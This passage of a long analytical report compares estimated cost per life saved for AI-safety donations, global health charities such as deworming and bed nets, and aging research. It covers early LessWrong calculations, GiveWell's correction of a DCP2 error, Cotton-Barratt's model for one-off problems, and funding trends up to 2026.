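Other people tried the same calculation with different inputs. In 2010 a LessWrong reader asked to see the calculations that were supposed to persuade people to give most of their money to the Singularity Institute. A commenter answered that rigorous ones were impossible but offered an example. The commenter assumed that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within a century, and that spending $10 million a year would cut this risk by a tenth by keeping the danger in the public eye and making researchers more careful. The commenter concluded that spending $1 billion over the hundred years would save about a million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each, and noted that the most efficient conventional charities did about as well.

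The commenter's arithmetic is wrong, and the mistake weakens their own case. A tenth of 1% of seven billion people is seven million, so each life costs about $143. The reader objected to the 1%, not the multiplication. They said they could not "pull out of my hat" a figure like that, and wanted the Institute to publish a paper setting out the formulas, the variables and the evidence for each. The commenter replied that people with no data have to use the probability they actually believe, and that refusing to choose a number usually amounts to choosing zero.

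*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* came out of an evening's brainstorming at a LessWrong "minicamp" on rationality. It has the merit of saying what the money would buy. The post assumes that a single researcher, chosen at random, will have the insight that makes powerful AI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Some researchers already do, and some never will. Another 30% would come round if they saw a hundred good papers on safety in the right journals. Each paper costs about $100,000, the price of a year of a graduate student's time, and the risk from AI is 10%. Then

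reduction in risk per dollar = (0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

The post multiplies this by the seven billion people alive and reports a little over two lives per dollar. The correct product is 21, so the reported figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. With the stated inputs, saving a life costs about five cents, less than half of Salamon's figure.

The author was suspicious of even the smaller figure and looked for what the model left out. The author wrote that promoting safety research would be an extraordinarily good deal unless there was a further penalty of at least a factor of 1,000, and found no such penalty. With the arithmetic corrected, it would take a penalty of a factor of 21,000 to raise the cost to $1,000 per life saved.

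One commenter proposed dividing the estimate of lives saved per dollar by ten to cover various omissions, and assuming only a 10% to 50% chance that a safety-conscious researcher would succeed. Together these adjustments divide the estimate by 20 to 100, but saving a life would still cost only one to five dollars. Another commenter pointed out that competing companies and armies may trade safety for speed, so the first to succeed is likely to be more reckless than a researcher picked at random. The same commenter added that if simple precautions were enough, any group clever enough to build AI would probably take them once it saw real progress.

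Yudkowsky's objection was more serious because it challenged the model's structure. He argued that taking safety seriously does not enable a researcher to build a safe AI, since that might require completely different technology from the design the researcher already had. Persuasion could usually do no more than make the researcher give up, and then the next one in line would destroy the world instead. On this view the hundred papers only delay the disaster, and the number of lives saved could be close to zero whatever the inputs are. He wrote that if convincing one person were enough, he would put practically all his efforts into publicity and academia.

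The author conceded that the model gave an overestimate but doubted that it was off by orders of magnitude. A researcher who took safety seriously would hand the project over to people who had studied the problem, and universities could do much of that study if they thought it worthwhile. Another commenter made a similar point, that universities have far more clever people than the Singularity Institute could ever hire, and the money to pay them. The papers could plausibly do good by this route, but the model describes a different one, and nobody in the discussion quantified this one. One commenter stressed that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the Institute did not advocate it.

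### Health figures moved too

A donor who distrusted all this could turn to global health, where specialists had counted the sick and calculated what treatments cost. But the low cost estimates there did not last either. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said a donor could save a life for $200, and many others repeated the figure. By 2011 it was clearly far too low. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for under $1,000, using assumptions it believed at the time were conservative. Its estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, was soon $1,600, and GiveWell correctly expected that number to rise. In 2023 Thorstad used an estimate of $5,000.

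Some of this rise reflects higher prices and the fact that the later figures are for different charities, but some reflects mistakes. The clearest error is an estimate in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a reference work by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two partners. The estimate put the cost of treating children for common intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, which made deworming the second most cost-effective health programme in the book. An article in *The Lancet*, GiveWell and Giving What We Can all cited the figure.

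GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) reports that GiveWell corresponded with six scholars over months to get the spreadsheet behind the estimate. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from relieving one symptom that roundworm can cause, delayed mental development. According to the spreadsheet, about 22% of children in Latin America had this symptom, it was nearly half as bad as death, and one pill removed it for a year.

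Three mistakes had produced that result. The source table gave 4,506 children per 100,000, or 45,060 per million, but the spreadsheet applied the 45,060 to a group of 208,530 children, which made the symptom look about five times too common. The table also counted children at risk, of whom only about 5% develop the symptom, and this exaggerated it another twentyfold. Finally, someone had switched the severity score for the mental delay, 0.024, with the score for a blocked intestine, 0.463. Together, they overstated the benefit from this symptom by a factor of about 1,850. The whole estimate was off by a smaller factor, 96, because the figures for other symptoms were less inaccurate.

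| Estimate for deworming | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| DCP2, intestinal worms, as published | $3.41 |
| The same, after GiveWell corrected five errors | $326.43 |
| The same, with lasting effects on children added | $138.28 |
| Separate estimate by Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer | $82.54 |
| GiveWell's best estimate for deworming in general | $30–$80 |

At 60 years of healthy life per death, as in the vaccine example, the published figure works out to about $205 per life saved, the corrected figure to $19,600, and GiveWell's best estimate to between $1,800 and $4,800. The true cost was probably between the published and corrected figures, because DCP2 had deliberately left out long-term effects. Cost also varied by region. GiveWell's final version of the corrected estimate was $77 per DALY in East Asia and the Pacific and $412 in the Middle East and North Africa.

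The chapter containing the $3.41 figure had 18 authors, many of them leading experts on these worms. GiveWell concluded that no expert could have checked the calculation independently, and that donors should rely even less than before on estimates whose workings are not public. GiveWell also reported its own mistakes. When it first wrote to the spreadsheet's author, it had found only four of the five errors and had made substantial errors when it tried to add the long-term effects. An outsider later worked through GiveWell's own spreadsheets and reported a couple more errors, none as dramatic, in a post for GiveWell (2013).

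### What errors of this size do to the comparison

Supporters of the Singularity Institute could point to the deworming case, in which a book backed by the World Bank was wrong by a factor of 96, as a reason not to dismiss AI estimates merely for being rough. Even if Salamon's figure were too optimistic by the same factor, saving a life would cost $12, still far below what any health charity could offer.

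The comparison is less favourable given how the deworming error was found. GiveWell became suspicious because the published cost did not match what it knew about the treatment, and another study had put the cost at $280. It could then check the spreadsheet against independent records. If 22% of Latin American children had such a severe disability, the region's children would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year to roundworm, but the official count was 31,000. There is no official count to check Salamon's 30% against, so a thousandfold error in it would be indistinguishable from a correct estimate. One bad number also does not show that health estimates in general are wrong by a factor of 96, since GiveWell chose this one partly because it looked odd and had not examined the rest of the book in the same depth.

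Later disagreements about health charities have mostly been smaller. New data on worm infections led GiveWell to raise its estimate for the END Fund, a deworming charity, from 4.8 to 10.5 times the value of giving people cash, mainly because the figures for Angola changed. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* proposes changes to the bed-net model that together would lower the estimated benefits by 29%. A donor can tolerate a revision of that size, or even a factor of two. No comparable process narrowed the range for AI risk. The forum estimates ran from five cents to $143 a life on their own inputs, and Yudkowsky's objection would raise the first of them without limit.

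The case for deworming now resembles the AI argument more than deworming's early supporters would have expected. It came to depend less on health and more on studies suggesting that treated children earn more as adults, though other studies found almost no effect. GiveWell's *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics* compares a deworming grant to a $10 raffle ticket that is worth $20 on average but will probably win nothing. GiveWell thinks deworming most likely does little or nothing for people's incomes, but funds it because the pills are cheap and the possible gain is large. It reserves its Top Charities Fund for programmes it is highly confident in, and makes deworming grants and others like them from a separate fund for donors who accept more risk.

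GiveWell does not require a programme to be likely to work, but it bases its odds for deworming on studies that followed treated children into adulthood, although those studies disagree. By Salamon's figures, each dollar had about a one in 900 million chance of saving the world, and no one had measured what a dollar of AI safety research had achieved.

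## Estimating how much an extra dollar achieves

The effect of a dollar was the weakest input in the calculation, because nobody knew how much research the problem needed. A single donor could make a difference if a safe design was a hundred good papers away, but even the Singularity Institute's whole budget would have little effect if the design needed thousands of researchers for decades. People could count the lives at stake and at least argue about the probability of a catastrophe, but their guesses about the work required could differ by a factor of a million, and they had no way to tell which guess was closer.

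In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained why the cost of solving some problems is hard to estimate. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but its cost is easy to estimate because the job is one known task repeated many times. Building the first economical fusion reactor or the first machine superintelligence is a one-time task. Progress so far is a poor guide to how much work remains, since one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty.

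### Scoring causes informally

GiveWell and 80,000 Hours first dealt with this by judging causes on a few broad qualities. In May 2012 GiveWell wrote that foundations usually choose their causes "from the heart" and ask critical questions only later, although it guessed that the choice of cause explains most of the difference in their impact. It looked for causes where the world falls far short of what it could be, and where businesses, voters and other large donors had little reason to close the gap. Because excellent results from existing funders could also be a sign of room for more, it did not treat a lack of other funders as good in itself.

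Global catastrophic risks are risks of worldwide disaster, whether or not the disaster could end humanity. They fitted these criteria well because no natural interest group lobbies for preparation. GiveWell examined 82 foundations and found two working on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other such risk apart from climate change.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013) includes a checklist for judging whether a cause is important, tractable and uncrowded. These terms came from GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and correspond to scale, tractability and neglectedness in the three-factor model. In a crowded cause, the best opportunities are already taken, as they were for the hypothetical vaccine charity once it had reached every child in the towns. 80,000 Hours advised against starting with a detailed expected-value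 estimate, because there was little data and a model could take a lot of work and still leave out factors that were hard to quantify.

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* scored each cause out of five for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Global catastrophic risks, including AI, got 4, 2 and 5, while global health got 2, 5 and 3. Adding the scores puts catastrophic risks ahead by 11 to 10, but the totals mean little because the scores do not correspond to any scale. The gap between 5 and 3 for uncrowdedness could mean that global health already receives twice as much money, or a thousand times as much. The two highest-scoring causes were research on priorities and promoting effective altruism. 80,000 Hours and its parent charity worked on these causes themselves, and 80,000 Hours warned readers about the possible bias.

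The low score for tractability partly reflects how 80,000 Hours defined it. A tractable cause had definite interventions backed by strong evidence, such as randomised trials. Work on AI risk could hardly score well by that definition, whether the problem was easy or hard.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, still chooses causes by these criteria. Its *Strategic cause selection* gives the example of lead poisoning, where a fund that spent $42 million in its first year more than tripled the rate of philanthropic spending.

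### Deriving a number from ignorance

Cotton-Barratt's model starts with a problem that takes a fixed amount of resources, *D*, to solve. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *D*. As a rough test of this ignorance, he suggests that no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

The simplest way to express this is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that *D* is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Suppose people have already spent *z* without success, and have a probability *p* of succeeding by the time the total reaches *y*. Then the chance that they succeed by some total *s* in between is

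*p* × ln(*s*/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *z* is $10 million, *y* is $1 billion and *p* is 0.5, each tenfold increase in spending has a 25% chance of bringing the solution, and each doubling about 7.5%. The doubling from $10 million to $20 million costs $10 million. The doubling from $500 million to $1 billion costs $500 million and buys the same chance.

The chance that the very next dollar solves the problem is the slope of this curve at *s* = *z*:

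chance per extra dollar = *k*/*z*, where *k* = *p*/ln(*y*/*z*)

In the example, *k* is 0.11 and the chance is about one in 92 million. A different distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI gives a similar result, a constant divided by *z*.

The reason for dividing by *z* is that another $10 million is a serious test of whether the problem is fairly easy when $10 million has already failed, but people would learn almost nothing from it after $10 billion of failure. This differs from the reason crowding matters for vaccines, because it does not depend on earlier donors having taken the best projects.

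The next step is to value a solution. If one donor doesn't pay for a piece of research, somebody else will probably do it later, so Cotton-Barratt counts mainly the benefit of getting the answer sooner. When a field spends *R* a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/*R* of a year. If funding grows by a fraction *f* each year, total spending takes about ln(*y*/*z*)/*f* years to reach *y*, so the chance of success in any one year is about *pf*/ln(*y*/*z*). The dollar is a smaller share of each later, larger budget, and its shares over all the years add up to about 1/(*fR*). With an annual benefit *B* from the solution, the growth rate cancels out:

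benefit per extra dollar = *pf*/ln(*y*/*z*) × *B* × 1/(*fR*) = *pB* / (*R* ln(*y*/*z*))

Here *B* is the scale of the problem, 1/*R* its neglectedness and *p*/ln(*y*/*z*) its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model and took the match as some evidence for it. The formula also defines tractability precisely, as how much a given percentage increase in resources raises the chance of success. In the example above, a 1% increase raises it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

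He also assumed that other funders would not react to the extra dollar, and that a solution would have the same present value whichever year it came. He thought the modelling assumptions would usually throw the estimate off by a factor of at most two or three.

Cotton-Barratt's *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* invites readers to try the formula and starts them off with nuclear fusion. He found a figure of $1.5 billion for current annual spending and raised it to $5 billion to allow for other inputs. He guessed that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy, and that it had a 50% chance of success by the time people had spent 100 times as much as they had so far. Then

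0.5 × $1,000 billion / ($5 billion × 4.6) = $22

of benefit for every dollar spent. He concluded that the world might be underinvesting in fusion and that a more careful calculation could be worthwhile. In the comments he applied the same formula to research on aging.

### What the model implies for AI

This example is this report's own, not Cotton-Barratt's. Suppose AI has a 7% chance of killing seven billion people. Salamon's 7% measured something else. A solution would then save 490 million lives in expectation. If there is an even chance of finding one by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, *k* is again 0.11, and the next dollar saves 0.11 × 490 million / *z* lives.

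| Spent so far | Lives saved by the next dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5.3 | $0.19 |
| $100 million | 0.53 | $1.90 |
| $1 billion | 0.053 | $19 |
| $10 billion | 0.0053 | $190 |

The first row comes close to Salamon's eight lives per dollar. Neglectedness accounts for the whole difference between the rows, because the risk, the population and *k* are the same in each. With these inputs, the field would have to spend about $270 billion before saving a life cost $5,000, as it does with bed nets.

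### When tractability matters after all

Cotton-Barratt suggested that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness, because the estimated benefit depends on the logarithm of the guess about how much more work a problem needs. In the fusion example, raising *y*/*z* from 100 to 10,000 lowers the benefit from $22 to $11 per dollar, and raising it to a million lowers the benefit to $7. A tenfold increase in annual spending would lower the benefit from $22 to $2.20. He argued that if a problem is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy, this part of tractability can hardly change the estimate by more than a factor of about ten.

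That conclusion covers only one part of tractability. The others are *p* and a correction, θ, for how far the real odds depart from an even spread over orders of magnitude. Neither is inside a logarithm, so an error in either carries through to the estimate in full, and either can be close to zero. Cotton-Barratt's example of a very low *p* is a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of money will produce, and his example of a very low θ is sending people to other stars, which may be possible but not soon. He advised using the simple formula only where a solution is plausible within a decade or two.

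The post *Against neglectedness* objects to using neglectedness to judge causes where progress does little good until everything comes together at the end. Cotton-Barratt's model already assumes that the benefit arrives all at once, and the argument for neglectedness still works because nobody knows how much a solution will cost. The objection succeeds when people know the cost fairly precisely. Suppose they are sure it will be between $900 million and $1.1 billion, with every figure in that range equally likely. When they have spent $10 million, the next dollar has no chance of solving the problem. When they have spent $1 billion without success, it has one chance in 100 million, so the more crowded cause is better for a small donor.

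Work can also come too early. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt said that work aimed at long-term scenarios might turn out to be "completely confused", because researchers had not been thinking about the right kind of thing. The article gives the example of a researcher who spends years making deep neural networks safe, but general AI then arrives with a different design. Instead, deep learning produced today's most capable systems, and the Singularity Institute's technical agenda, one of the two main bodies of work in 2014, had put little emphasis on it. Some of the agenda's theory may still prove useful. But if only a thousandth of a project's results remain relevant, a dollar spent on it achieves a thousandth of what the formula gives.

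The formula also leaves out harm, because all its inputs are positive and its result can't fall below zero. 80,000 Hours pointed out that research into the risks of synthetic biology could accidentally reveal a dangerous use of it, and gave this as a reason for the low tractability score. Similarly, a safety technique that made AI systems more useful might speed up the development of powerful ones. A project that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount has an expected benefit of zero, however few people work on the problem.

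Cotton-Barratt's claim is reasonable for fusion, where most people agree that a reactor is possible and that work towards one helps. Sceptics doubted both points about AI. Yudkowsky was not a sceptic, but his objection to the hundred-papers model implies that *p* is near zero for money spent on persuasion.

### Why existential risk needed other tools

A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how he would use the formula for existential risks, where the benefit might be almost infinite. He answered that comparing them with other goods would take "extra tools". *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a later report on how to divide work between AI arriving soon and AI arriving late, gives one reason: people lack a good sense of how much ordinary good a given reduction in existential risk is worth. Ordinary goods may also affect the risk indirectly. The report compares only different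 kinds of work on existential risk, so the unknown exchange rate between risk reduction and ordinary good cancels out.

Timing is another difficulty, because the annual benefit *B* has no obvious meaning for AI safety. If fusion arrives ten years late, the world loses only ten years of benefits, whereas a way to make AI safe is worth nothing if it arrives after the catastrophe, and having it ten years before anyone needs it may add little. Cotton-Barratt also changes the amount to divide by, making the chance of success from extra work inversely proportional to total spending up to the time people need the solution, including money that nobody has given yet.

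In the table above, a dollar appears to save five lives when the field has spent $10 million. But if others go on to spend $1 billion before powerful AI arrives, that early dollar adds only one more dollar to the billion and saves about 0.05 lives. It keeps its advantage if it attracts other money. If the field grows in proportion to what it has already received, a dollar added to the first $10 million becomes $100 added to the eventual billion, which again saves about five lives.

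An early donor who gave to AI safety because it was neglected was therefore betting either that few others would follow or that others would follow because of the donation. The argument for giving to a neglected cause is weakest if other donors would have funded it later anyway.

### Spending then and now

Funding for AI safety did grow. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Singularity Institute (by then MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety. The best overview of recent years is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It lists the main funders, whose donations add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

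| Year | Estimated total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | AI Impacts |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | AI Impacts |
| 2025 | $570 million | Manifund |
| 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion | Manifund |

The two sets of figures measure different things. AI Impacts counted spending by groups that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligence, using rough guesses for companies. It left out mainstream computer science on related questions, such as verifying that software does what it should. Cotton-Barratt said to include a fraction of such work. If that fraction came to $16 million a year in 2014, the field was ten times less neglected than it looked. Manifund counts grants, some of them twice, but leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own research.

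Most of the recent money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of these commitments will pay for several years of work, but annual funding is now roughly a thousand times the 2014 figure and more than a third of what Cotton-Barratt assumed for fusion.

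In the illustration, counting only the $2.4 billion for 2025 and 2026 brings the cost per life saved to about $45, up from 19 cents when the field had spent $10 million. That is still less than a hundredth of the cost with bed nets, but the comparison now depends much more on inputs that nobody can check. A more sceptical donor might put the risk from AI at 1%, and the chance of solving the problem within a hundredfold increase in spending at 3%. When the field had spent $10 million, this donor could have saved a life for about $22 and should have preferred AI safety by a wide margin. At $2.4 billion the cost is about $5,300, roughly the same as with bed nets, so neglectedness no longer makes up for this much scepticism about AI risk.

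According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. If total spending reaches $30 billion before anyone needs the solution, the illustration's original inputs give about $560 per life, and the sceptical donor's give about $66,000. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. In that case, the total would have less time to grow, and each dollar would achieve more.

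Measuring the effort in dollars also overstates its growth. AI Impacts noted that a low-paid researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI would add about ten times as much to its spending figures, without necessarily achieving ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this by letting users measure resources in researcher-years, and warned that doubling a field's budget does not bring in twice as many equally good people. Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. In the recruitment post, it expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It made these claims while trying to hire, but if they are right, skilled people are now much scarcer than money, and a donor's next dollar may achieve less than the formula suggests.

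## Comparison with research on aging

Research on aging was AI risk's closest rival for donations, because it appealed to many of the same people and offered an uncertain chance of an enormous benefit. The best-known charity was the SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence) Foundation, which pursued the ideas of the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. De Grey divides the damage of aging into seven kinds, including the loss of cells, the build-up of junk inside and between them, and the stiffening of tissue. He proposes to repair the damage without first working out everything that causes it. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Living to 1000*, he argues that this would work even for the brain, since doctors could restore a young adult's mix of cells and molecules without understanding how the brain operates.

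De Grey estimated a 50% chance that, with enough funding, therapies developed within 25 years would add 30 healthy years to the lives of people already aged 60. Those people might then live long enough to benefit from better therapies. If the therapies kept improving faster than people aged, nobody would have to die of old age. He also gave a 10% chance that success would take more than a century.

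De Grey advised the Singularity Institute, and Peter Thiel took an interest in both causes. The Institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that it had raised $500,000 to $700,000 in a year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

In an interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Cost of SENS* (2004), de Grey said he needed up to $100 million a year for about ten years for work on mice. He hoped to take two-year-old mice, which normally have a year left, and give them at least three more healthy years. People often treated this billion dollars as the price of ending aging, but the blog guessed that human therapies might need ten times as much money. Fight Aging!'s *500 Scientists* (2008) still gives a billion dollars as the cost for mice.

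### A donor's question in 2009

In 2009 a LessWrong user with $1,000 to donate asked why he should give any of it to the Singularity Institute instead of SENS. He had given about six times as much to SENS as to the Institute. He thought friendly AI was the bigger goal, but SENS seemed more likely to succeed first, and its success would stop deaths from aging and help keep him alive if AI took a long time. He was also almost sure that more money would speed up SENS, because it would pay for more laboratory staff and better equipment. He couldn't see such a direct link between donations and progress at the Institute, though he admitted he knew less about its work.

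Yudkowsky was reluctant to compete with the SENS Foundation, which he saw as an ally. He thought that good publicity for either organisation helped both, so he usually avoided this kind of pitch. He passed the question to Salamon and the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

Salamon replied that the Institute was short of money and had a backlog of papers its staff had no time to write. A donation of $1,000 would buy nearly a month's work from someone like its summer fellows. The 2009 summer programme had brought in 15 people for varying periods at a cost of about $30,000, and they had completed some papers. This showed that money would produce papers, but not how much the papers would reduce the risk.

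She offered her figure of eight lives per dollar, which she called very crude. She applied it to donations to the Institute itself, as Kruel later reported, and added that the number of future lives was orders of magnitude larger. She suggested that the donor work out a similar figure for SENS by estimating how many years sooner it would make the therapies available, counting the people who would benefit, and allowing for the chance that a catastrophe came first.

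### What a healthy year might cost

A commenter began such an estimate in about 2011, in the LessWrong discussion *Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?*. The commenter wrote that bringing effective therapies forward by one day could avert more than 100,000 deaths, which would be worth $100 million at $1,000 a life. At that price, de Grey's billion dollars would do as much good as the best health charities if it brought the therapies forward by ten days. To match Salamon's figure, SENS would have to save 490 million lives for $61 million, which would mean bringing the therapies forward by more than 13 years.

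The commenter still leaned towards GiveWell's charities because preventing infectious disease in poor countries was so cheap, but listed several points in favour of SENS. Rich countries would pay for the therapies once they existed, whereas charity must also pay to produce new treatments for the very poor. Early successes might also attract much larger funders.

The therapies would prevent 100,000 deaths a day only if nearly everyone got them at once. Another user objected that they would go to rich people, and a supporter of SENS answered that mass production would make them affordable and that savings on care for the old would offset the cost. If the therapies reached only a fifth of the people who needed them, the billion dollars would have to bring them forward by 50 days instead of ten to save as many lives. An old person who gains 30 years also gains half as much as a child who would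 otherwise have lost 60.

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt applied his formula for problems of unknown difficulty to stopping most of the aging processes in cells. His inputs, posted under *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, were current spending of $1 billion a year, a benefit of 250 million QALYs a year, and a 20% chance of success by the time people had spent 300 times as much as they had so far. Then

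0.2 × 250 million / ($1 billion × 5.7) = 0.0088 QALYs per dollar

or about $114 per QALY. He reached 250 million by supposing that 100 million people die each year and that a quarter of them would gain ten years. The actual number of deaths was about 57 million, which raises the cost to $200. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| None | $114 |
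| 57 million deaths a year, not 100 million | $200 |
| 20% chance after 10 times past spending, not 300 | $46 |
| 20% chance after 10,000 times past spending | $184 |
| Current spending of $100 million a year, not $1 billion | $11 |
| Current spending of $10 billion a year | $1,141 |

Cotton-Barratt found it hardest to guess what multiple of past spending would be needed. He thought ten times would be too little and 10,000 times more than enough. As with fusion, this multiple affects the estimate much less than current spending does, and current spending depends on what counts as aging research. The SENS Foundation had about $4 million a year, while stem cell researchers had billions, much of it for other purposes. He thought his figure of $1 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

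His estimate made aging research slightly less promising than the best health programmes. An earlier estimate he had prepared for a conference talk was a couple of orders of magnitude better, and he supposed he had been in a more optimistic mood when he made it.

Hourglass Magazine's *Cost-Effectiveness of Aging Research* (2018) used the same model and has the same problem of definition. It gives a cost of $42 per DALY if only research specifically on aging counts as current spending, and $1,050 if all research on age-related disease does. It is cautious in one respect, since it counts the benefit of postponing disease by ten years but not any extra years of life. But its average value for tractability is 0.56, while Cotton-Barratt's inputs give 0.035. With his value, the two costs rise to about $670 and $17,000. The magazine compared its results with bed nets at $437.50 per DALY (the inputs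 it quotes give $246), so with this one change aging research is less cost-effective than bed nets under either definition.

The lowest estimate came from a 2014 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author supposed that $1 billion in donations would lead, within 30 years, to therapies that add 30 healthy years, and that without those donations somebody else would fund the work ten years later. The donations would then help everyone who died during those ten years:

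57 million deaths × 10 years × 30 years of life = 17 billion years of life

The estimate works out to $0.059 per year of life. The author warned readers not to take the figure literally and in 2019 added a note calling the whole post obviously wrong.

The estimate treats success as certain and uses de Grey's budget for mice as the cost of human therapies. The author called the ten-year delay completely arbitrary. One commenter thought most of the inputs were too optimistic, but not nearly enough to rule out the idea. If SENS has a 1% chance of success, a year of life still costs less than $6. If the work also costs $10 billion and the donations speed it up by one year instead of ten, the cost rises to about $585.

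The delay depends on who else would pay. One LessWrong user doubted that SENS would stay short of money when it could offer rich donors longer lives. Another replied that Bill Gates and Warren Buffett were giving to the poor instead. The first user turned out to be partly right. By 2017 companies working on aging had attracted about $1 billion in investment, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging* (2017), while the SENS Foundation had spent only $5 million in 2014.

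### Speed or safety

Even the most optimistic of these estimates would not persuade a donor who counts all future people to favour aging research over reducing extinction risk. If a billion dollars did gain 17 billion years of life, it would do as much good as cutting extinction risk by one in 60 million, using Bostrom's figure for a long future on Earth alone. Even *Why SENS makes sense*, a later defence of the charity, ranks aging second or third, behind existential risk, for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare.

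For a donor who counts only people alive now, extinction would mean losing about 240 billion years of life, assuming ordinary lifespans. Saving the same 17 billion years would then require cutting the risk by about seven percentage points, which is much harder to achieve. De Grey took roughly this view. He told 80,000 Hours that he had never been convinced that losing everyone at once was much worse than losing 150,000 people a day. He accepted that extinction would mean fewer people in the long run, but did not see why that mattered. He also supported work on AI because he thought AI done right would defeat aging too, but he expected a lot of progress against aging to come first.

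The interviewer pressed de Grey to estimate what a donation to SENS would gain. He answered that the gain had to be infinite, because people who no longer aged would have no definite life expectancy. This is a mistake, since they would still die of other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live another 1,400 years on average.

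In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of the galaxies by over ten million years. This holds only if it does not matter who settles them. People alive now would not live through such a delay, and Bostrom accepted that a donor who counts only them would have to weigh speed against safety.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom analyzes this trade-off for superintelligent AI, which he expects could provide rejuvenation therapies. If the only options are to launch it now or never, and people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This comparison overstates the case for launching now, because people can also wait for safer systems. When Bostrom includes that option, the best delay is typically a few years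 at most, but longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

The delays are so short because, by his figure, 170,000 people die each day. That is 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. For present people, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, and a cut of one point justifies waiting a little over a year. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, points out that this exclusive focus on living people is uncharacteristic of Bostrom, who leaves the case for future people to later work.

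This also means the two causes could help each other. If therapies for aging halved the death rate, present people could wait about twice as long for the same improvement in AI safety without a higher risk of dying first. The 2009 donor had a similar idea when he hoped SENS would keep him alive in case friendly AI came late.

### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

GiveWell had only begun to consider medical research in November 2011, according to a statement quoted in *Why haven't the good people at GiveWell written more about anti-aging research?*. In 2012, de Grey argued to Karnofsky on GiveWell's email list that defeating aging even a few years sooner would do so much good that a tiny chance of success would justify the cost. Supporters of the Singularity Institute made the same kind of argument for AI safety.

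Karnofsky agreed that a treatment to delay or reverse aging would be enormously valuable. But he pointed out that the US National Institute on Aging's division for the biology of aging had a budget of about $175 million a year, and asked how SENS was different. De Grey said that government reviewers avoided risky projects and judged proposals within single disciplines, while his plan needed several. Karnofsky thought this was partly true, but that talented academics often find a way to pursue promising work. He said he lacked the expertise to judge the plan, and was waiting for the opinion of Dario Amodei, then an academic scientist and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had already told him of seeing no outstanding research programmes going unfunded.

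Open Philanthropy published its own assessment in 2017, after two scientific advisers had spent about six weeks on the subject. It thought some lines of research could plausibly add several years of healthy life within 10 to 20 years. One was the removal of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die. Mice had lived about 25% longer when researchers removed some of these cells. The strongest argument for funding was that more people might reach the ages that some already reach. Open Philanthropy saw no promising research that would extend life indefinitely in the next few decades.

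Beckstead, by then a program officer there, estimated at least a 93% chance that no set of treatments would be shown by 2067 to add 25 years to the average lifespan of healthy adults. De Grey had given even odds of a larger gain in half the time if he got the money. Beckstead's forecast does not apply if AI or something else causes a historically exceptional acceleration in science.

Open Philanthropy also doubted that a funder should concentrate on projects labelled as aging research. It suggested that a funder trying to defeat aging 30 years earlier should have put much of the money into gene sequencing, microscopy and basic cell biology. The field was also not especially neglected. Foundations and non-profits were spending about $80 million a year on it, over seven times what AI Impacts forecast for AI safety in 2017. The American government reported spending $2.7 billion, although it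 was unclear how much of that concerned the basic causes of aging.

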